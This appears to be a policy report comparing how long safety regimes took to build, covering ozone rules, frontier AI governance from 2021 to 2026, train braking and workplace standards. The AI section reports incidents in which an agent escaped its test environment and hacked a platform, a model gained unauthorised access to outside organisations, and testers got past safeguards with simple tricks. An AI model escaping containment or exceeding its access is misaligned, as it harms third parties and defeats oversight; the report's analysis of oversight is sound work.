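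CFCs were relatively easy to replace in spray cans because manufacturers could switch to other propellants that were often cheaper. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982. But their use in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing, and by 1987 production was back to roughly its 1974 level.

Meanwhile, the science began to look less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. The lower estimate would have given anyone waiting for better evidence good reason to worry less, shortly before the worst news arrived.

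The United Nations Environment Programme decided in 1981 to have experts draft a treaty, and they first met in January 1982. The negotiators soon disagreed about which controls to adopt. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFCs in spray cans, which would cost them very little because most of them had already done so. The European Community wanted a limit on production capacity, which would also cost it very little because its companies had plenty of unused capacity.

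Negotiators settled for the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed its members to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third, a loss that none of the models had predicted.

### The Montreal Protocol

Negotiations on limits began in December 1986 and took only nine months. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it came into force on 1 January 1989. They then tightened it twice before the first reduction was due.

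| Agreement | CFC limits in rich countries | CFC limits in developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | No increase above 1986 levels from 1989; 20% less from 1993; 50% less from 1998 | The same, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | None after 2000 | None after 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 | None after 2010 |

Nobody had yet proved what caused the Antarctic hole. The negotiators deliberately left it out of their discussions, and the aircraft measurements that firmly linked it to chlorine came out two weeks after they finished. The Protocol's preamble includes the phrase "precautionary measures". Governments could agree this early partly because the first step was small. Companies had almost two years before the freeze and six before any cuts.

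The 1987 limits were too weak to protect the ozone layer. In the example above, the total keeps growing even after emissions are halved. The Protocol was useful because governments could strengthen it quickly. They had to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, with advice from panels of scientists and engineers. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes the four-yearly scientific assessments as direct input to the treaty process.

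After a review, the members can adjust the size and timing of cuts for any chemical already on the list. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if they fail. The change binds every member after six months, including those who voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. By comparison, the IAEA's board approved stronger nuclear inspections in 1997, but each country could choose whether to accept them.

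Adding a new chemical takes an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. In London, the members used an adjustment to phase out CFCs and an amendment to add carbon tetrachloride, a solvent also used to make CFCs.

Two other features persuaded countries to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to restrict trade in products containing them. A country that stayed out would lose many of its customers and suppliers. The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay for developing countries to switch to other chemicals. China and India had refused to join without such help, and both joined soon afterwards. Every country eventually ratified the Protocol.

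The fund still operates. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

### When did the Protocol start to work?

World use of CFCs fell 90 percent, from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 tonnes in 2001. The Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out of all ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent by 2026. The atmosphere responded much more slowly. Chlorine from these chemicals peaked in the lower atmosphere in 1993 and had fallen by only about 11 percent by 2020. Over Antarctica, which the air takes several years to reach, the chemicals peaked around 2000. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that they have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone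 hole.

The Protocol's effectiveness date therefore depends heavily on what one measures:

| Measure | Year |
|---|---|
| Limits on CFCs take effect | 1989 |
| Chlorine in the lower atmosphere begins to fall | 1994 |
| Rich countries end CFC production for most uses | 1996 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica begin to fall | About 2000 |
| Developing countries end CFC production for most uses | 2010 |
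| Ozone returns to its 1980 level outside the polar regions | About 2040 |
| Ozone returns to its 1980 level over the Arctic | About 2045 |
| Ozone returns to its 1980 level over Antarctica | About 2066 |

The last three dates are forecasts from the 2022 scientific assessment and may change soon, since the next full assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). Even a return to the 1980 level would not quite be a full recovery. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* used models to show that ozone in the upper stratosphere was already falling detectably between 1950 and 1964. It also found a clear recovery there between 2000 and 2014.

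The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of recovery because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, according to NOAA, because the ring of wind around Antarctica was unusually strong. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

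### Damage that breaks no rules

Almost every country has obeyed the Protocol, yet the expected date of recovery has moved later. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* compares two official forecasts of when chlorine in the stratosphere will return to its 1980 level. The 2006 forecast was 2049, and the 2022 forecast was 2066. Part of the change came from better estimates of how long the chemicals last, but people had also released more than scientists expected, much of it legally, from old equipment and chemical plants.

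Chemical plants use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, which means they turn them into other chemicals. The Montreal Protocol doesn't limit this use, because in the 1990s experts estimated that well-run plants would leak only about 0.5 percent of what they produced and expected production to shrink. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical leakage at 3.6 percent and reports that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Together, these figures imply leaks roughly 19 times as large as the old estimate would give for the amount used in 2000.

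Reimann and colleagues then projected when chlorine over the middle latitudes would return to its 1980 level. (Ozone there should recover sooner than chlorine, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone.)

| Leakage from feedstocks | Chlorine returns to its 1980 level |
|---|---|
| Current rates | 2073 |
| 0.5% | 2066 |
| None | 2065 |

Nearly all of the possible gain would come from running plants as well as the experts originally assumed. Susan Solomon, one of the scientists who linked CFCs to the Antarctic hole, calls feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years*. The exemption may have been reasonable in the 1990s, but it was a mistake to leave it unchanged for decades while the assumptions behind it stopped being true.

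### The CFC-11 emissions

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the amount in the air had been falling about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. Somebody had to be releasing roughly 13,000 tonnes a year more than before, although governments reported almost no production.

Old refrigerators and foam leak CFC-11 too, but those leaks couldn't easily explain a sudden increase. The difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which meant the new source was in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also contained other industrial gases, which pointed to eastern Asia.

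That July, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese factories had admitted to using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, mainly because it was cheap and worked well. In 2019 another group of scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the global increase to eastern China, especially the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected foam factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted some of the producers. Global emissions fell sharply in 2019, to about their pre-2012 level.

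The illegal emissions therefore went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of them, and ended within about two years of publication. The scientists' method resembles the IAEA's accounting for plutonium, because both compare the amount expected with the amount measured. But the scientists did not need permission to enter a factory, since they could measure the emissions from another country.

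They were also lucky that the factories stood upwind of two good measuring stations. Nobody has firmly located the source of the rest of the increase, and similar emissions from much of Africa or South America would be harder to trace. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed adding stations in such regions but could not agree on how to run them. The University of Maryland reports that cheating has played only a minor part in ozone depletion, so the gaps in monitoring have probably done little damage so far.

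### Was this an easy case?

Sceptics often say that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes instead, and there is a lot of truth in this. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and could expect to profit from more expensive replacements. Governments could also control CFCs by tracking the output of a small number of factories, without having to monitor every refrigerator owner.

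However, most of the substitutes were not ready in 1987. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them in about five years if regulation created a market. It did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after governments had signed the Protocol and scientists had found ozone losses outside Antarctica as well. The prospect of limits helped produce the substitutes, so a government that had waited for substitutes before setting limits might have waited a long time.

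The substitutes also caused problems. The first ones, called HCFCs, still destroy some ozone. Companies then moved to HFCs, which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments amended the Protocol in Kigali to reduce them. Some of the chemicals now replacing HFCs are made from carbon tetrachloride, which destroys ozone when it leaks.

Governments probably moved so fast after 1987 because there were few producers and substitutes were expected. These factors don't explain the previous thirteen years, when the same companies already dominated the market and mostly opposed regulation.

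### The four dates

| Date | Year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | About 1980 | The Antarctic hole begins to appear |
| Recognition | 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their warning |
| Start | 1981 | The UN Environment Programme decides to have a treaty drafted |
| Effectiveness | 1994 | Chlorine in the lower atmosphere begins to fall |

The warning came about 6 years before the hazard, but the regime came 14 years after it. The lag from warning to regime was 20 years, and the regime took 13 years to build.

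I used 1994 instead of 1989 because a limit on new CFCs does little for the ozone layer while the amount in the air is still growing. Counting from 1981, the build time would be 8 years if it ended in 1989 and 29 years if it ended in 2010, when the phase-out reached developing countries. The arrival date is also debatable. If the slight thinning that models show by 1964 counts as the harm, the regime was 30 years late and the warning came 10 years after the damage began.

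## Rules and institutions for frontier AI, 2021 to 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. As with CFCs in the 1970s, a few companies make most of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number at roughly five. Unlike the CFC case, the AI case is unfinished. Governments are still building the rules, so any build time measured in December 2026 is a minimum.

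### When did people recognise the hazard?

The rules are meant to stop AI models from helping someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and from acting outside their developers' control. At least three different years could count as the year these dangers were recognized.

The earliest date is 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that people might lose control of a machine much smarter than themselves. The next is 2023. That May, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI was openly asking for licensing in this period, and governments met for the first AI Safety Summit.

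The third candidate is 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing such worries. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares 2026) describes a July incident as the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation on its own.

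The best date for recognition of the danger is 2023. The events of 2026 showed that models could already do harm, so 2026 is better used as the arrival date. Using 2026 for recognition would be like dating the ozone warning to the discovery of the Antarctic hole instead of to Molina and Rowland's paper.

This section dates recognition to 2023 because by then researchers could test the models they were worried about. The year 2014 is a stronger alternative, since a recognition date needs only a credible expert warning, and Teller's committee also worked on paper. But the committee could study real reactor designs, whereas Bostrom was writing in 2014 about a machine that nobody knew how to build. Choosing 2023 makes governments look faster to respond, and counting from 2014 would add nine years to the lags below.

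### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use, banning a few uses and setting strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force 39 months after the proposal, but most of its rules began to apply later.

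| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Eight banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
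| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that already have safety laws (originally 2 August 2027) |

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models matter most for frontier AI. Developers of the most advanced models must tell the European Commission about them, then assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control. These duties became binding in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the AI Office spent that year receiving information from companies and discussing how they could improve.

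The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### How late standards delayed the high-risk rules

The Act sets requirements, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust, but leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it has met the legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what "robust" means, and the regulator may disagree.

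The Commission tried to avoid a delay by requesting the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. It took 41 months, longer than the three years ISO allows on its default track. The other standards are still unfinished.

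Many governments were also late in choosing the national authorities that would enforce the rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards or other support were ready, but no later than a set date. The final amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set fixed dates instead and cited delays with both the standards and the national authorities as reasons for the postponement. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the amendment took effect, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

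Fixed dates were probably the better choice. Companies employ many of the experts who write standards, so a law that waits for the standards gives those companies a reason to work slowly. But the new dates will help only if the standards arrive in time for companies to use them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment merely "bought (itself) more time". The standards bodies' record so far somewhat supports the second point.

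The EU avoided this problem with frontier models by not waiting for standards, which the Commission had still not requested in October 2026. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice in about ten months, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. The code gives companies no presumption of conformity, but it was ready when the first duties took effect in August 2025. A regulator short of time can start with a weaker document and replace it later, much as NIH started with the Asilomar statement.

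### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients.

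The EU AI Office was already looking into two incidents from the summer of 2026, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the office documents, but it thought these were insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

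According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission then asked for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, some researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check details such as how much computing power a company used.

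Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's employees work on AI safety. The Digital Omnibus directs the Commission to give the office enough permanent experts, but leaves the funding to the normal budget process. Forty is far more than the four people the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had when it began evaluating reactors in 1955. However, the AEC received a detailed hazard report on each reactor before construction, and reactor designs changed much more slowly than AI models do.

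### The AI institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, at the time of the first summit. Neither country had to pass a law first, because the institutes would test models by agreement with the companies.

The British institute had results by April 2024, five months after it was founded. According to Longterm Wiki, the models could do intermediate cybersecurity tasks and had PhD-level biology knowledge, and simple tricks got past their safeguards. Five months slightly understates the time needed, since the institute grew out of a taskforce to which the government had promised £100 million in April 2023. Counting from then, the first published tests took about a year.

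The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. It worked with the British institute to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in October 2024, about eleven months after its own announcement.

So a government that hires good people can begin testing in about a year, whereas the IAEA's nuclear inspectors made their first visit five years after the agency opened. The British body, now called the UK AI Security Institute, has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, over twice the number of people working on safety at the AI Office. But it cannot order a company to do anything.

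Running tests is also easier than interpreting the results. In July 2026 the institute warned that lower-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For example, if a model can break into a certain network on one attempt in a hundred, a test that allows only a few attempts will probably miss that ability.

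| Attempts in the test | Chance that every attempt fails |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

A tester who can afford only ten attempts at a dangerous task will usually conclude that the model can't do it, even though a criminal with money for more attempts may succeed. The IAEA's plutonium measurements had a similar weakness, but AI testers can reduce this error by spending more. They can't do much about a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for.

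### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws on frontier AI. These laws mainly require the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents.

California's SB 53 took effect within twelve months of its introduction. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025 as a narrower bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing centre. He added its main provisions, the transparency duties, only on 9 July 2025, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The governor signed the bill in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than six months after Wiener added the transparency duties.

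But Wiener had already introduced a tougher bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it. The governor then convened a group of experts, and Wiener used their recommendations in SB 53. Because SB 53 grew out of the earlier bill, the better figure is 23 months, counted from February 2024.

New York's RAISE Act will take 22 months to go from introduction to taking effect. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so more than half of the time comes after the signature.

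These laws came quickly partly because they require little that didn't already exist. The largest developers had already been publishing safety policies, so nobody had to invent a test or train inspectors first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines SB 53 a year after it passed and argues that California's choices in implementing it will matter well beyond the state. Verification is the hard part, because a company can publish a thorough safety plan and then not follow it, and an official who has only the plan won't know.

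### The federal bills

The United States had no federal law on frontier AI safety in early December 2026, but Congress had started to move faster. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework so far, but would do more harm than good as long as it overrode state laws so broadly. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the two representatives introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.

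In September, Senate negotiators considered letting the government block unsafe models while overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That month, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

By December there were three main bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

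| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Safety standards | Binding | A licence before release | No binding federal standards |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models become more capable. It is the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. She and her colleagues published only an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline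 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and had draft text about two weeks later.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it is signed. Hashim and colleagues call this delay its biggest problem and "a very, very long wait". Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 expire, so even the two that already have formal text will probably have to start again. If the president signed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, which would be quick, most of it would apply from January 2029.

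Yet 18 months is short compared with the earlier cases. NIH needed almost as long just to write guidelines for research it already funded. A new regulator would have to write standards, hire evaluators and place them in companies in about the same time. Cutting the 18 months to six would probably leave the regulator with legal duties but no staff to carry them out. While it debates the bill, Congress could save more time by paying CAISI to recruit and draft standards.

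The draft gives the Commerce Secretary power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. That could be very useful, but until the evaluators arrive, the Secretary would depend on CAISI's tests and on what companies choose to disclose to identify which model to halt.

In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force without waiting for Congress. The group is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. Such executive action is fast, but a later president could drop it just as quickly.

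### Designs for a US regulator

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which stockbrokers fund and a government agency supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. They could choose whether to take part at first, but would later have to do so to sell in the United States. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

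The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes this form of regulator as reasonable but lists several unsolved problems. Companies would pay for their own evaluation, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities too generously before the 2008 financial crisis. A body that tests every frontier model before release would also learn about new ways to attack computers, which would make it a target for spies. Most of the people who know how to run the tests already work for AI companies, and there is no settled science of testing.

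A safety body run by AI companies would have much in common with INPO, the nuclear utilities' own safety institute. Its main advantage is that it could start before Congress acts. But INPO worked alongside a regulator with inspectors at every plant, and serious lapses still happened. INPO also had a strong motive to prevent accidents, because another one anywhere could have ruined every utility. AI companies compete much more directly than utilities do.

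In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) prefers a public agency with about five members. It would have to report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation, and it could make rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders. Sunstein would like it to be independent of the president but doubts that the Supreme Court would allow this.

The choice between private and government assessors affects how long an assessment system takes to build. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that one proposed framework relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from scratch. With only about five companies to assess, the government might do the work faster and more independently. The institute also warns that a rule requiring models to pass a test before release is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with the releases, which is a concern for nearly every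 design.

### Which stages are complete

| | Statute | Detailed rules | Test methods | Staff | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Done | Code of Practice, no standards | Early | 40 on safety | Under way, mostly self-declared |
| EU high-risk rules | Done | One standard published | Early | Some national authorities late | From December 2027 |
| UK institute | None | None | Early | Over 100 technical staff | Voluntary |
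| CAISI | None | None | Early | Too few to test every release | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Done | In the statute | Not required | No inspectorate | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Done | In preparation | Not required | New office planned | From January 2027 |
| US federal bills | Pending | None | Would rely on CAISI and others | None | None |

In Europe, a lack of test methods and staff is now a bigger obstacle than a lack of statutes. The US federal government still has nearly all of this work to do. Spending more on testing research would help all of these institutions and would require no legal powers.

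There is no evidence yet that any of these rules or institutions has reduced the hazard. The British institute has found weaknesses in safeguards, which developers can fix, but nobody has measured whether this makes serious misuse less common. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened, and both companies are based in California. The law was never meant to stop a model from escaping a test, so the incidents don't prove it useless, but they do suggest that publishing a safety plan is not enough.

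### The four dates

The EU dates cover only its rules on general-purpose models, and the last American date assumes that the SAFE AI Act becomes law in mid-2027.

| Date | European Union | United States, federal |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 2026 for serious hacking; unknown for worse harms | The same |
| Recognition | 2023: leading scientists and company heads warn the public | The same |
| Start | 2023: legislators work general-purpose models into the Act | 2023: the government announces its AI institute |
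| Effectiveness | Not before August 2026 | Not before 2029 |

The lag and the build time are both at least 3 years in the EU. Counting from the April 2021 proposal would make the build time at least 5 years, but the Commission wrote that proposal mainly for other hazards. Legislators saved time in 2023 because they could add to an existing bill. For the United States, both figures would be at least 6 years, and the regime would arrive at least 3 years after AI models became able to hack.

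The EU's regime does not yet have an effectiveness date, though one could argue for 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained power to stop violations. NIH got its date on similar grounds, but it reviewed experiments before it paid for them, while the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details months after their models had broken into other people's systems. By late November the Office had not publicly ordered either company to change anything. The regime will have an effectiveness date if the Office can find the next serious violation itself and stop it.

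## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Frontier AI is the only one of the six cases whose regime has no effectiveness date yet. Reactors, nuclear safeguards and AI have two rows each in the table because their parts developed at different speeds. The first binding rule means the first rule after the recognition date that companies, researchers or governments had to obey, whether or not it worked.

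| Regime | Recognition | Start | First binding rule | Effectiveness | Lag (years) | Build time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1817 | 1848 | 1838 | 1853 | 36 | 5 |
| Reactor design and siting | 1947 | 1947 | 1954 | 1957 | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor operation | 1975 | 1979 | About 1980 | About 1985 | 10 | 6 |
| Safeguards, declared material | 1945 | 1953 | 1961 | 1977 | 32 | 24 |
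| Safeguards, undeclared material | 1946 | 1991 | 1971 | 1997 | 51 | 6 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 3 | 2 |
| Ozone | 1974 | 1981 | 1989 | 1994 | 20 | 13 |
| Frontier AI, EU | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | Not before August 2026 | At least 3 | At least 3 |
| Frontier AI, US federal | 2023 | 2023 | None | Not before 2029 | At least 6 | At least 6 |

For the seven finished regimes, the median lag is 20 years and the median build time is 6 years. The lags total 162 years, and people spent only 66 of them building. The other 96 years passed before anyone started on the regime that later worked, and steamboat boilers and undeclared nuclear material account for 76 of those 96.

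Six years understates the time needed, though, because several of the fastest cases built on earlier work. If that work is counted, the boiler case took about 10 years and the undeclared nuclear material case took 44.

In some cases, a working regime came many years after the binding rule. The gap was 15 years for steamboats and 26 for undeclared nuclear material, where inspectors had a formal right that they never used. The median gap is 5 years. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models became binding in August 2025, so the same gap would mean a working regime in 2030.

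### Four explanations of speed

A safety institution might be quick to build because a disaster has just frightened people into acting, because there are few actors to control, because the technical methods already exist, or because the builder has direct power, such as being able to refuse a grant or licence. The next table lists the regimes from fastest to slowest, with AI at the end.

| Regime | Build time | Slowest stage | Disaster before the start | Few actors | Methods in hand | Direct power |
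|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 2 | Detailed rules | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Steamboat boilers | 5 | Statute | Repeated explosions | No | Yes | No |
| Reactor operation | 6 | Training and inspectors | Three Mile Island | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Undeclared material | 6 | Agreeing on new powers | Iraq's secret plants | No | Partly | No |
| Reactor design | 10 | Research and standards | No | Yes | No | Yes |
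| Ozone | 13 | Negotiation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Declared material | 24 | Consent of governments | No | No | No | No |
| AI, EU | 3+ | Standards and test methods | No | Yes | No | Since August 2026 |
| AI, US federal | 6+ | Statute | No | Yes | No | No |

Whether technical methods were available fits the build times best. The four builds that took six years or less could use methods that were at least partly worked out, and the three that took ten years or more could not. This is weak evidence, since there are only seven finished builds and knowing that a build was quick makes it easier to judge its methods "partly" ready. Still, the explanation makes sense, because a legislature can pass a law in weeks if it has to but can't make scientists know how to measure something.

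Direct power lets a government skip the wait for a statute, but that doesn't help much if research is the slowest stage. NIH had direct power and took 2 years, while the Atomic Energy Commission took 10 even though it owned the fuel.

Having few actors also doesn't distinguish the institutions that were built quickly from those built slowly. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, yet the CFC regime took 13 years to build. Its negotiators were governments, and there were many of them.

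Disasters seem to affect when work on a safety institution starts more than how long it takes to build. The *Moselle* explosion hurried Congress into passing the weak steamboat law of 1838. American railways are a better test because a disaster there led to a law that eventually worked.

### Automatic train braking

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train if the driver misses a signal, goes too fast or is about to hit another train. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran into a freight train at Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. The driver had probably missed a red signal while texting. Congress was already working on a rail safety bill, and the president signed it 34 days after the crash, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018).

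The law gave railways until the end of 2015 to install the system on their main passenger lines and on busy lines that carried certain toxic chemicals. They couldn't do it in time, so Congress moved the deadline to 2018, with up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020), the US rail safety regulator, announced on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, that the system was working on all 57,536 required miles.

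The build took 12 years instead of the planned 7, even though the law was in place and only 41 railways had to comply. Much of the difficulty was technical. Trains often run on other companies' tracks, so every railway's locomotives had to work with its neighbours' equipment. The railways also needed radio frequencies. The disaster had sped up the passage of the law, but it could do little to speed up the testing.

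The lag is harder to measure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, says it called for the system for more than 50 years. NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents the system would have prevented, beginning with a 1969 collision in Darien, Connecticut. NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) puts the deaths at almost 300.

The railwayman Schanoes, in *Congratulations, NTSB!*, thinks the 50-year claim is wrong. In 1970 the NTSB asked only for a study of whether some form of automatic control was feasible where passenger trains meet. The regulator replied in 1972 that it didn't seem possible yet, and the board closed the matter as acceptable. About 15 years later the Burlington Northern railway began developing a real system. It worked on parts of the network, but the company never rolled it out.

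Schanoes is right that 1970 is too early for this particular technology. The board put automatic train control on its first list of most wanted improvements in 1990, and counting from then would make the lag 30 years. But people had recognised the underlying hazard long before 1970. In 1922, federal regulators ordered 49 railways to install simpler automatic braking devices.

Some of the delay also came from a judgement about cost. The rail regulator told Congress in 2004 that the system would cost more than its direct safety benefits were worth, and it later estimated the full cost at about $14 billion. Three hundred deaths in fifty years is about six a year. A government could reasonably have spent that money on something that saved more people, so a long lag doesn't always mean officials were negligent.

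### Fifty-eight workplace standards

GAO's study of US workplace safety standards is especially useful because it covers every significant standard OSHA finished over three decades, which avoids the risk of choosing cases selectively. The standards took an average of 93 months, or about 7.8 years. The median is about the same, so a few very slow standards don't explain the high average. The middle half took between roughly 4 and 11 years.

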